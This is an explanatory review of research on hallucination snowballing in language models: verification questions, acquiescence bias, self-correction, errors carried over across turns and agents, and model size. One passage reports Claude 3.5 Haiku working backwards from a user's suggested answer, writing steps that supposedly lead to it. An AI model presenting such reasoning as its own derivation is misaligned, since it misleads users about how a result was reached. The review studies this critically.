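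(Two of ChatGPT's senator figures differ from the printed ones, which do not match the counts beside them. In 2023 it rejected 98 of 153 false claims, which is 64% and not 69%. The 2024 figure divides by 471 errors, although there were 371.)

In 2023 ChatGPT accepted most of its own false factorisations, so most of its errors about primes did not count as snowballed under Zhang and colleagues' definition. GPT-4 produced a snowballed claim in 1,086 of its 1,500 answers, or 72%. Zhang and colleagues chose the questions to provoke such errors, so this rate is little evidence of how often they occur in ordinary use.

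### Why the first word is often wrong

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when a model states its answer before explaining it and the problem requires more successive steps than the model can carry out before writing a single token.

The second condition rests on complexity theory. To produce a token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Many calculations can run side by side within a layer, but a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. Tracing a route involves such dependent calculations, since the cities within reach after three flights depend on where the second flight ended. The argument uses a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), who showed that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve in one step only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however large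 the input. If some widely held conjectures are true, finding routes and testing for primes are both outside this class.

The argument applies to the prime number and flight questions but not to the senator questions, which require the model to recall and compare facts. GPT-4 still got 87% of the senator questions wrong, so the pattern can occur without a long chain of steps.

Even for the other two sets, the theorem doesn't prove that the model must fail. It concerns inputs that grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues note that it applies only above a certain level of difficulty. Any composite number below 20,000 is divisible by at least one of the 34 primes up to 139, so a large network could in principle test them all in parallel. A simpler explanation may account for the errors about primes. Only about 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so "not prime" is a good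 guess for a model that has to answer immediately.

### Reasoning before the answer

If committing to an answer too early causes the errors, having the model reason first should prevent them. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question and checked the answers by hand. The table gives the number of answers out of 1,500.

| Model | Wrong, direct question | Wrong, step by step | With a snowballed claim, direct question | With a snowballed claim, step by step |
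|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 902 | 141 | 619 | 123 |
| GPT-4 | 1,251 | 58 | 1,086 | 55 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1,000 | 1,003 | 946 | 937 |

With the prompt, snowballing became rare in GPT-4's answers, falling from 1,086 cases to 55. The paper reports that those 55 still made up about 95% of the model's 58 remaining errors. Llama did not improve overall. It did better on the flight and senator questions but got 73% of the prime-number questions wrong, compared with 50% without the prompt.

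One of ChatGPT's remaining errors shows that a model can commit to a false claim in the middle of its reasoning. It wrote that there were three onward flights from city E, when the list had only two. It then named a third flight, to city C, and used it as the next leg of the route. In a separate session, it recognised that no such flight existed.

The prompt was also much less effective on questions that combined three of the original ones, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. (The paper's example is faulty because 2171 is 13 × 167, so it isn't prime.) ChatGPT got 60% of these combined questions wrong and GPT-4 57%, and on average two thirds or more of the errors contained snowballed claims. Zhang and colleagues found that the models again tended to commit to an answer before working it out.

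Changing how tokens were chosen made little difference. Raising the temperature gives less probable tokens a better chance of being chosen. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 lowered GPT-4's average error rate only from 83.4% to 81.7%, and the share of false claims it recognised from 87% to 85%. Beam search, tested only on Llama, left the average error rate at 66.7%, with fewer errors about primes and more about senators.

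### Does "No" show that the model knows better?

The correct answer to a verification question about a false claim is "No", so a model that tends to answer "No" whatever the question would appear to recognise its errors.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concludes that models are biased towards answering "no", whatever "no" means. The study put questions about legal texts to five models in several wordings. In English, when the question named two options, such as "valid" or "void", GPT-4o chose the second 37% of the time. When the question named only the first option and asked for yes or no, GPT-4o rejected that option 63% of the time. All five models shifted in this direction.

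His counts better fit a slightly different reading, in which the models seem to lean towards rejecting whatever option the question puts forward. When he asked whether the model disagreed with the first option, "No" meant accepting it. GPT-4o answered "No" only 1,476 times, though it had accepted the same option 2,129 times under the neutral wording. The other four models also accepted it less often than under the neutral wording. The distinction hardly matters for a verification question, since both tendencies favour "No" when the model is asked whether 13 divides 9677.

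In the snowballing study, ChatGPT in 2023 accepted 63% of its false factorisations, which a strong general bias towards "No" would have prevented. By March 2024, however, it may have developed such a bias on questions about numbers. It called 95% of the primes "not prime", up from 68%, and rejected 99% of its false factorisations, up from 37%. A growing tendency to answer "No" to these questions would produce both changes. It cannot explain the results for the questions about senators and flights, where ChatGPT's wrong answers were "Yes" and also became more common.

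Rejecting false claims is evidence that a model recognizes them only to the extent that it rejects them more often than true claims. The models' rejection rate for true claims is missing. For a model that rejects 87% of false claims, the difference is 82 percentage points if it rejects 5% of true claims, but only 37 points if it rejects 50%. The 50% rate is plausible, because GPT-4 endorsed only about half of its own true claims when Tu and colleagues asked it about biographies.

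Some verification questions also differ from the claim they are meant to test. GPT-4 wrote that the New Hampshire senator John P. Hale graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended the University of Pennsylvania's law school. When asked whether the University of Pennsylvania was his alma mater, it said no and named Bowdoin. A person who believed the original claim could give the same answer if they took "alma mater" to mean the college where Hale first graduated.

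Apart from any bias, answering a narrow yes/no question is easier than writing an explanation. To look for a factor of 9677, the model has to search through candidates, while checking 13 takes one division. GPT-4 could fail at the search and succeed at the check even if its first word influenced neither. A correct check shows that the model has the relevant ability, but not whether the earlier "No" kept the model from using it.

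Four controls would settle most of this:

- Ask about true claims as well. Since 13 × 744 is 9672, a model that can recognise false factors should say that 13 does divide 9672. In the flight set, true claims are already available. One of GPT-4's false routes consisted of five flights, four of which were on the list.
- Reverse the wording, for example by asking whether dividing 9677 by 13 leaves a remainder. The right answer is then "Yes".
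- Ask the same verification question in a fresh session and again directly after the model's wrong answer. The question is equally narrow both times, so any difference must come from the earlier text.
- Write the first word for the model, sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No", and measure how often it corrects a wrong one.

### Showing a model its own first answer

Later experiments apply controls similar to the last two to other tasks. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then to give a final answer. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also included advice attributed to another model.

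Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Its confidence, measured from the probabilities it gave to the two options, was almost exactly right when the first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high, even though the answer added no information about the city.

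Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model kept its answers simply by copying them. They asked it which of two numbers is even and then displayed the wrong choice as its own. The model changed that choice 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed choice was right. So it did reconsider the question, and on a task this easy it usually rejected the displayed answer when it was wrong. The model also overreacted to advice that contradicted a hidden answer, with its confidence falling about 2.6 times as far as the stated reliability of the advice justified.

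This is good evidence that, for the same question, making an answer visible to a model increases its commitment to that answer. But the models did not have to explain their answers, so the experiment does not show that commitment produces further false claims.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, varied who appeared to have made an error. He placed the same wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and checked whether the model reached the right answer. He defines the blind spot as

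1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text / accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without thinking, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from Anthropic. The user's errors and the model's own were identical, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference in recovery. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own text, the blind spot shrank by 89%, which also suggests that the models were able to correct these errors but didn't.

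Part of the gap may come from the chat format. The model has to reply to a user's message, and it can object in that reply. After "The answer is 3" in its own text, the model may treat the answer as complete and stop. Tsui acknowledges that his design cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

The result was much weaker for errors that models had made themselves. When these errors were presented as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, compared with 67% to 94% in the snowballing study. The two studies used different tasks and also gave the models different amounts of help. Zhang and colleagues picked out the false claim and asked about it alone, whereas Tsui presented the whole faulty answer and left the model to find the error. High recognition rates may therefore depend on someone first identifying the claim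 to check.

### Working backwards from a given answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. In one case, the model had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8 (in radians it is about 0.76). The trace indicated that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 in the next step. Suppressing the internal features involved moved its output away from 0.8.

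When the user suggested a different answer, the model wrote different steps that led to that answer. When the problem called for the square root of 0.64, which the model could compute, it reached the right result whatever the user suggested. As with the latitudes and the even numbers, an answer already in the text has the most influence when the model cannot easily work out its own.

The case shows how a stated conclusion can determine the steps that supposedly lead to it, but the conclusion came from the user, not from the model's own first word. It is also a single, deliberately constructed example, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They could not trace why the model used the hint in the first place.

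"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, it often had candidate rhyme words active before it began the second line. This complicates the idea that a model produces its explanation only after its answer. GPT-4 might likewise have been preparing a faulty factorisation when it wrote "No". The factorisation would then be a cause of the wrong answer rather than a later defence of it, and we can't tell which from the order of the words.

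### Thinking models

The latest runs Zhang and colleagues report are from March 2024, before the first thinking models. Thinking models reason before they answer, as the step-by-step prompt requires, so they would probably get few of the 1,500 questions wrong. It is an open question whether they commit to early guesses within their reasoning.

The evidence so far is mixed. Kumaran and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early thinking model from OpenAI, also kept a visible answer more often than a hidden one. Tsui, by contrast, found small or even negative blind spots in thinking models, which means that some recovered from errors in their own text at least as often as from a user's. (The next section covers thinking as a remedy for errors in a conversation's history.)

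*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes what looks like snowballing within a model's reasoning. Asked about an award, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b suggested "maybe in 2005". When set to reason for longer, it invented supporting details, became more confident and gave a wrong answer. This would count as snowballing under the 2023 definition only if the model also rejected those details when asked about them separately.

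The closest test on more recent models uses planted errors rather than the model's own. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models 460 questions on science and programming, with either true or false background statements added. Accuracy was 7.7 points lower on average with false statements than with true ones, and models rarely both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%, but its responses averaged only about 45 tokens, so it wrote out very little reasoning. The true statements may also have raised the scores used for comparison.

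Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 312 papers and reports on false claims in model reasoning. The only direct evidence they found that models reuse errors comes from an attack that plants forged reasoning in a system's memory. They note that reasoning traces containing a wrong fact end in wrong answers more often, but that hard questions could cause both. They propose an experiment that would plant supported, unsupported and refuted premises, vary whether the model gets an independent correction, and measure how often later steps rely on each premise.

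## Errors carried over from earlier turns

In a conversation, the model reads its own previous replies each time it answers, so a mistake in one turn becomes part of the context for every later turn. This also makes conversations convenient for experiments, because a researcher can rewrite an earlier reply, leave the user's messages unchanged and let the model continue.

### Planting errors in a running total

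Sinha and colleagues used this approach to find out why per-turn accuracy falls in their running-total task. The model has the dictionary of word values in its context, so it doesn't need world knowledge or a plan.

A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the total should be 40, but the model has written 43. If the next word is worth 5, then 48 is a correct turn. An old error therefore can't lower the score just by staying in the sum, so a fall in accuracy means the model is making new errors.

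The growing length of the context could cause these slips. So could self-conditioning, in which a model errs more often because its context contains its own earlier errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. With a share of zero, the history is just as long but contains no errors. This corrected history allows two comparisons:

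effect of length = accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 100 with a corrected history

effect of errors = accuracy at turn 100 with a corrected history − accuracy at turn 100 with planted errors

For example, a model might score 99% at turn 1. At turn 100, it might score 90% with a corrected history and 60% when half the history is wrong. Length would then account for 9 points of the decline and the errors in the history for another 30.

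Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a corrected history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models. Three very large ones, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate as the planted errors increased.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of in-context learning, models' ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The prompt begins with worked examples for the model to imitate, and the model's own earlier answers look like more of them. If many of those answers are wrong, another wrong answer becomes a more likely continuation. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which may be why size doesn't help. The experiment shows that earlier errors affect later answers, but it doesn't test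 this explanation.

### Thinking, self-checks and shorter histories

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Written reasoning alone did not prevent self-conditioning. Models that reasoned only when prompted still became less accurate as the number of planted errors increased.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains thinking models by rewarding correct results, may make them less inclined to continue whatever pattern they see. The chat format also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

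*Pigeonholing* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may not be enough by itself. It found that models repeat a mistake more often as the chat history grows, and that ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers did not solve the problem. Adding artificial errors to the training conversations improved performance by 43–60% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

Sinha and colleagues got mixed results when they told models to verify the previous total at each turn and, if necessary, recalculate it from the beginning. Gemma 3 models, reasoning in writing, did better in the early turns, but the checks then used up the available context and accuracy collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

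Trimming the history worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept up the task for longer when it was given only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it was given, the better it did. Keeping a running total suits this method unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

In ordinary conversations, models often seem to answer well without most of the history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested four models on real conversations. Cutting each earlier reply to a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the latest exchange, often preserved answer quality while using about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense on their own.

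### A counter that follows the last value

A model can also carry an old error forward without making a new one. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers. The model's answers stayed in its history, and Serval scored each part of the task separately.

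In 20 runs, the model made no errors in the counter in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up experiment, Serval raised the counter in one of the model's earlier answers by 10, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

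Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, every turn after the planted error would be correct, because the model still adds one each time. So the two experiments found different kinds of carry-over. A wrong value persists in the ledger because the model calculates each count from the one before, whereas in the running total, a history full of errors makes new errors more likely.

A single correction often failed to restore the correct count. Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, which made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. After the first error in each of those 15 runs, one reminder gave the correct count. The counter never returned to the correct value in five runs, and it recovered and stayed correct to the end in only four. Repeating the reminder before every message prevented all counter errors, while neutral text of the same length did not. However,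 the reminders came from a program that had access to the correct count, which a real assistant may not have.

The ledger also shows that late errors don't require self-conditioning. Qwen3-8B became worse at recognising repeated codes after step 200. When Serval counted only steps where the history contained no errors of any kind, the error rate on one computer still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, and a second computer gave similar figures. Five late errors are too few for a firm conclusion, but the task also gets harder, because the list of codes to remember keeps growing and the repeats separated by the longest gaps can occur only late.

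### False descriptions of a picture

*Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested planted errors on factual content, using 4,973 conversations in which the model appears to have already described a photograph. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions and included a false detail in each, such as an object that was not there or the wrong colour. The user then asks about that detail, with the photograph still available to the model.

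For comparison, the researchers asked the same question with no earlier conversation, after a correct description, and after an unrelated exchange. The flip rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly with no earlier conversation but answers with the planted falsehood after the false description.

| Model | No earlier text | Correct description | Unrelated exchange | False description | Flip rate |
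|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 71% | 89% | 65% | 15% | 78% |
| CogVLM | 75% | 93% | 75% | 3% | 93% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 78% | 88% | 75% | 20% | 72% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62% | 75% | 56% | 21% | 66% |
| GPT-4V | 60% | not reported | not reported | 52% | 23% |

The unrelated exchange lowered accuracy by only a few points, so the extra text explains little of the drop. A correct description raised accuracy well above what the models reached from the photograph alone. This suggests the models took the answer from the text whenever it contained one, whether or not that answer was right.

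GPT-4V was much less affected than the open models, and it sometimes corrected the false description. Its accuracy without earlier text may be too low for a fair comparison, though, because it refused to answer about 12% of those questions.

The question asked without earlier text serves as a verification question. But the design makes copying the error easy, because the user asks about the detail that the description gets wrong. A question about something else in the photograph would probably have produced a smaller effect.

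Zhong and colleagues also ran a smaller study with errors that three models had made themselves. They asked each model about its errors both in the same conversation and separately. For questions that a model answered correctly when asked separately, more than 59% of its answers in the conversation still repeated the earlier hallucination. The effect therefore also occurs with errors that researchers didn't invent. All these models date from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

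### Three-turn conversations

Experiments with planted errors show that errors can carry over from earlier turns, but not how much this contributes to errors in ordinary use. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in more natural conversations. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

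The model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims. For each claim it checks, an automated judge looks up the cited source. The claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge marks a whole reply as a hallucination if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. Averaged over the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it.

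Fan and colleagues publish the rates for each turn only as curves, which rise from turn to turn for law, research and medicine, and fall for programming. They attribute the rise to models conditioning on their own mistakes. As evidence, in the research conversations they counted how many of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later.

| Model | Wrong references in turn 1 | Repeated later | Share |
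|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Some of these repetitions are probably carry-over, but the counts lack a baseline. A follow-up question on the same topic can justify citing the same source twice, so a useful comparison would be the share of correct references that are repeated. A model might also invent the same reference again in a fresh session. Thinking had no consistent effect, as the share of repeated references rose with thinking for GPT-5 and fell for GPT-5.2, so it may help less here than it did in the running total.

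Changes in the difficulty of the questions could explain much of the rise. In the legal conversations, for example, the simulated user is instructed to ask a specific follow-up about precedents, cases or principles, and a narrower question about law probably calls for less familiar facts. Fan and colleagues attribute the falling error rate in programming to a change in difficulty, because those conversations often begin with a request to build something and end with a request to fix a single function, which is usually easier.

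Asking the third question without the earlier replies would help separate the two causes. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on other tasks, including mathematics, programming and summarising, in which the user reveals the instructions bit by bit. They replayed 2,973 conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The final answers improved by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. This average combines any harm from earlier mistakes with any benefit from useful earlier work.

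Particular replies mattered much more. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received all the instructions at once. They replaced one earlier reply at a time and had the model redo the rest of the conversation. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of the conversations, though most replies made no difference. That figure is inflated because several new attempts at a failed conversation will sometimes succeed by luck. But in a subset with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply still helped more than running the conversation again.

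Other evidence points to a larger role for earlier replies. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) used GPT-4o to review conversations that ended in a wrong answer, and GPT-4o attributed more than 70–90% of the failures to the tested model's earlier replies. That figure covers only failures, so it isn't directly comparable with an average over all conversations. A judge also can't tell from a transcript whether the model would have failed without those earlier replies.

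### Agents and pipelines

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated how many resembled self-conditioning. The share was about 20% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% on simulated household tasks. In one shopping example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are judgements from reading the records, since nobody reran the tasks with the early mistakes removed.

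Agents recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs containing errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. In pairs of errors from the same run, agents recovered from the later error 76% of the time when both were of the same type and 48% of the time when they were of different types. *When to Intervene?* suggests that an earlier recovery gives the agent a fix it can reuse. Past errors would then be useful, which is the opposite of self-conditioning, but the difference may also arise because some types of error are easier to fix.

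Cleaning up an agent's history is riskier than cleaning up the history in the running-total task, because an agent's mistakes can have effects outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points after the agents had entered a wrong value in a planning task, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan, and had another model take over.

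When the history included a truthful note about the mistake and the correct value, 66% of the next few entries ended up correct, compared with 51% after an empty note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to suggest that the agent had entered the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The wrong value was still in the plan, and the false history may have made the new model less likely to fix it. The two edits also differ in position and apparent author, so Pakhomov and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to honesty.

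Errors can also pass from one agent to another. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) chained four agents: the first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes, the third wrote a report and the fourth reviewed it. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first stage. In their example, a false cost figure for Boeing leads to a false growth rate and then to a paragraph about rising costs. GPT-4o, judging without the sources, detected 72.0% of the errors after the first stage but only 50.9% after the last. In a second experiment, automatic checks against the correct figures after each handover left 16.2% of the errors in the final report, compared with 58.4% for a single check at the end. Singh and Pawar attribute this difference to timing, but the earlier checks also passed corrections to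 the next agent, while the final check could only flag errors.

### When an earlier error affects later claims

These effects are far larger than the one Zhao and colleagues found. When they falsified the first sentence of a biography, GPT-4o's later claims remained about as accurate as before. Part of the reason for the difference is that later statements in many of these tests depend directly on the error. The next count is the last count plus one, a growth rate is calculated from the cost figure, and the false description of a photograph contains an answer to the user's question. In the biographies, few later claims depended on the altered details.

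The errors in the running total require a different explanation, because the scoring excludes errors that the model only carries forward. The model is probably imitating earlier mistakes in the history. The history contains up to a hundred answers in the same format, and many or all of them can be wrong. A biography with one altered sentence gives the model no such pattern to imitate, because each sentence covers something new.

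Access to the correct information does not explain the difference. GPT-4o could ignore a false city because it had access to the right one, but the image models still had the photograph and mostly followed the false text. The models keeping a running total also had access to the dictionary throughout.

If carry-over depends on dependence and imitation, it should be much stronger if researchers changed the biography experiment to falsify a fact that shapes the rest of the text, such as the person's profession, or to place the biography after several others full of errors. None of these studies tried either change. Imitation should also matter more for weaker models, because a model that gets four claims in ten wrong has many more of its own errors to imitate than one that gets one in twenty wrong.

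## Model size and the chance that one error leads to another

In Chakrabarti's July 2026 study, larger models start their answers with far fewer errors than smaller ones. Their error rate then rises by a larger factor, but they usually still make fewer errors overall. The study claims more than these data support. Its subtitle is "Hallucinations Snowball Faster in Bigger Language Models", and its abstract opens by calling bigger models less reliable. If models imitate their own mistakes, small models should be affected most, and Chakrabarti came close to concluding the opposite.

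### Error rates at the start and the end

Chakrabarti tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, two OLMo 3 models and three Llama 3 models, none in thinking mode. The prompts asked for biographies of 64 people from Min and colleagues' set, answers on 401 topics from LongFact++, and texts on 48 WildHallucinations subjects, half of which have no Wikipedia page. Anthropic's Claude extracted the claims and checked them by web search or, for WildHallucinations, against a fixed set of web pages.

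For each model and data set, he fitted a logistic curve:

log-odds of an error = a + b · position + u

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Position runs from 0 at the first claim to 1 at the last. The term u gives each response its own baseline, so that differences between easy and hard subjects do not distort the slope b. His main measure is the relative rise, (end − start) / start. Multiplying the starting error rate by (1 + relative rise) gives the error rate at the end. The table shows this end rate for biographies, with 95% intervals for the relative rise.

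| Model | Start | End | Rise in points | Relative rise | Odds of error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97% | 99% | 2 | 2% ± 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | 95% | 5 | 6% ± 3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 92% | 26 | 39% ± 10 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 69% | 27 | 63% ± 24 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16% | 36% | 20 | 127% ± 60 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% | 45% | 32 | 230% ± 79 | 5.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 72% | 28 | 63% ± 24 | 3.2 |
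| OLMo 3.1 32B | 28% | 35% | 7 | 25% ± 41 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 94% | 24 | 35% ± 10 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% | 54% | 19 | 53% ± 32 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 29% | 18 | 174% ± 79 | 3.4 |

By the relative measure, Qwen3-32B degrades about six times as much as Qwen3-4B. In percentage points, the increases are closer, at 32 for Qwen3-32B and 26 for Qwen3-4B. The larger model is also wrong less often on its last claim than the smaller one is on its first. These figures are imprecise, since with the starting error rate held at 14%, the interval for Qwen3-32B gives a final error rate between 35% and 56%.

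Much of the reported effect of model size comes from measuring degradation as a relative increase in error rate. The abstract reports that degradation grows up to 39-fold with size, based on increases of 230% for Qwen3-32B and 6% for Qwen3-1.7B. But Qwen3-1.7B starts with 90% of its claims wrong, so its error rate could rise by at most 11% before every claim was false. The same absolute rise is also a larger relative increase when the starting rate is lower. For example, a rise of 20 percentage points doubles a starting rate of 20% but adds only a quarter to a starting rate of 80%.

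In the biographies, among models whose error rates had room to rise, the size of the rise shows no clear trend with model size. In percentage points, error rates rise less for the larger OLMo and Llama models than for the smaller ones. The odds of an error, which have no upper limit, grow slightly more in Qwen3-4B than in Qwen3-32B.

The other two data sets fit his claim better. On LongFact++, the odds of an error grow 1.5-fold over the course of an answer from Qwen3-0.6B and 3.1-fold over one from Qwen3-32B. They also grow more in the larger OLMo and Llama models. On WildHallucinations, the error rate rises from 89% at the start of an answer to 92% at the end for Qwen3-0.6B, and from 45% to 85% for Qwen3-32B. The larger model's error rate is therefore about half the smaller model's at the start but only slightly lower at the end. Qwen3-32B also did worse on average than Qwen3-14B, with 37%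 of its claims supported compared with 42%.

The study is inconsistent about where its starting rates come from. According to a table caption, they come from the logistic fit. According to the limitations section, they come from a separate linear fit, which would mean that the end rates above combine two fits. The numbers are consistent with the caption. For Qwen3-32B, the unrounded starting rate is 13.8%, or −1.83 in log-odds. Adding the published slope of 1.65 gives −0.18, or 45%.

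The choice of fit still matters. The logistic curve describes a response with a typical baseline, while the linear fit, published only for Qwen3 biographies, pools the claims from all responses. In the linear fit, the error rate rises from 20% to 43% for Qwen3-32B and from 57% to 81% for Qwen3-4B, so the increase in percentage points is slightly larger for the smaller model.

### Easy facts and hard facts

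These biographies were also short. The Qwen3 models averaged between 4.5 and 8.3 claims per biography, so the end of a response is often around its eighth claim, and a single easy opening claim has a large influence on the slope.

Larger models could show steeper error curves even when no error affects any other, if size helps more with well-known facts than with obscure ones. Suppose a small model gets 60% of easy facts wrong and 90% of hard ones, while a large model gets 5% and 40% wrong. If both begin with the easy facts, the relative rise in error rate is 50% for the small model and 700% for the large one.

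Chakrabarti split the WildHallucinations subjects by whether they have a Wikipedia page. Error rates rose with position in all eleven models for both groups, and the rise was statistically significant in ten models for subjects with a page and in six for subjects without one. He concludes that how much a model can know about a subject changes the starting error rate but doesn't remove the rise. But the split only separates well-covered subjects from poorly covered ones, so within either group the eighth claim about a subject can still be harder than the first.

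### What follows a false claim

For four Qwen3 models, he also counted how often one false claim directly followed another in the LongFact++ answers. The table covers only responses that contain both supported and unsupported claims. This is meant to exclude subjects on which a model has complete information or none.

| Model | Error after a supported claim | Error after an unsupported claim | Difference in points | Ratio |
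|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 | 1.71 |

Both chances of error fall as the models grow. The difference between them is 6 points for the smallest model and 20 for the next smallest, then stays almost the same. The ratio keeps rising because the difference stays at about 20 points while the base rate falls. For Qwen3-0.6B, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because the base rate was 74% and the other chance could be at most 100%.

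Pooling easy and hard subjects can produce a ratio above 1, just as it can produce the runs of right and wrong answers that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found. For example, if half the responses have a 20% error rate, half have a 60% rate, and claims within each response are independent, the pooled chance of an error is 50% after a false claim and 33% after a true one, a ratio of 1.5. Leaving out responses that are entirely right or wrong does not remove this effect, because the rest still differ in difficulty.

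The trend with size is also less regular when the model always picks its most probable token. On a subset of 32 prompts, the ratio was then 1.43 for the smallest model, peaked at 2.14 for Qwen3-4B and was 1.79 for Qwen3-14B. Because this method involves no random draws, the clustering must come from something else, such as a confident mistake or several hard claims in a row.

### Disagreement with a stronger model

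Random draws matter because they are where Chakrabarti locates the mechanism. He compares the model with a stronger one, which he calls the oracle and which is usually the largest model in the same family. For each candidate token x at a given point in the text, he computes

δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability for the token and p_O is the stronger model's. A positive δ means the model rates the token as more likely than the stronger model does. He then averages over the candidates, weighting each by p_M. The average of δ is a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL, and the average of its square splits into two parts:

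average of δ² = KL² + variance of δ

He calls the KL the bias and the variance the risk. The KL equals the average negative log probability that the stronger model assigns to the model's choices, minus the model's own entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidates.

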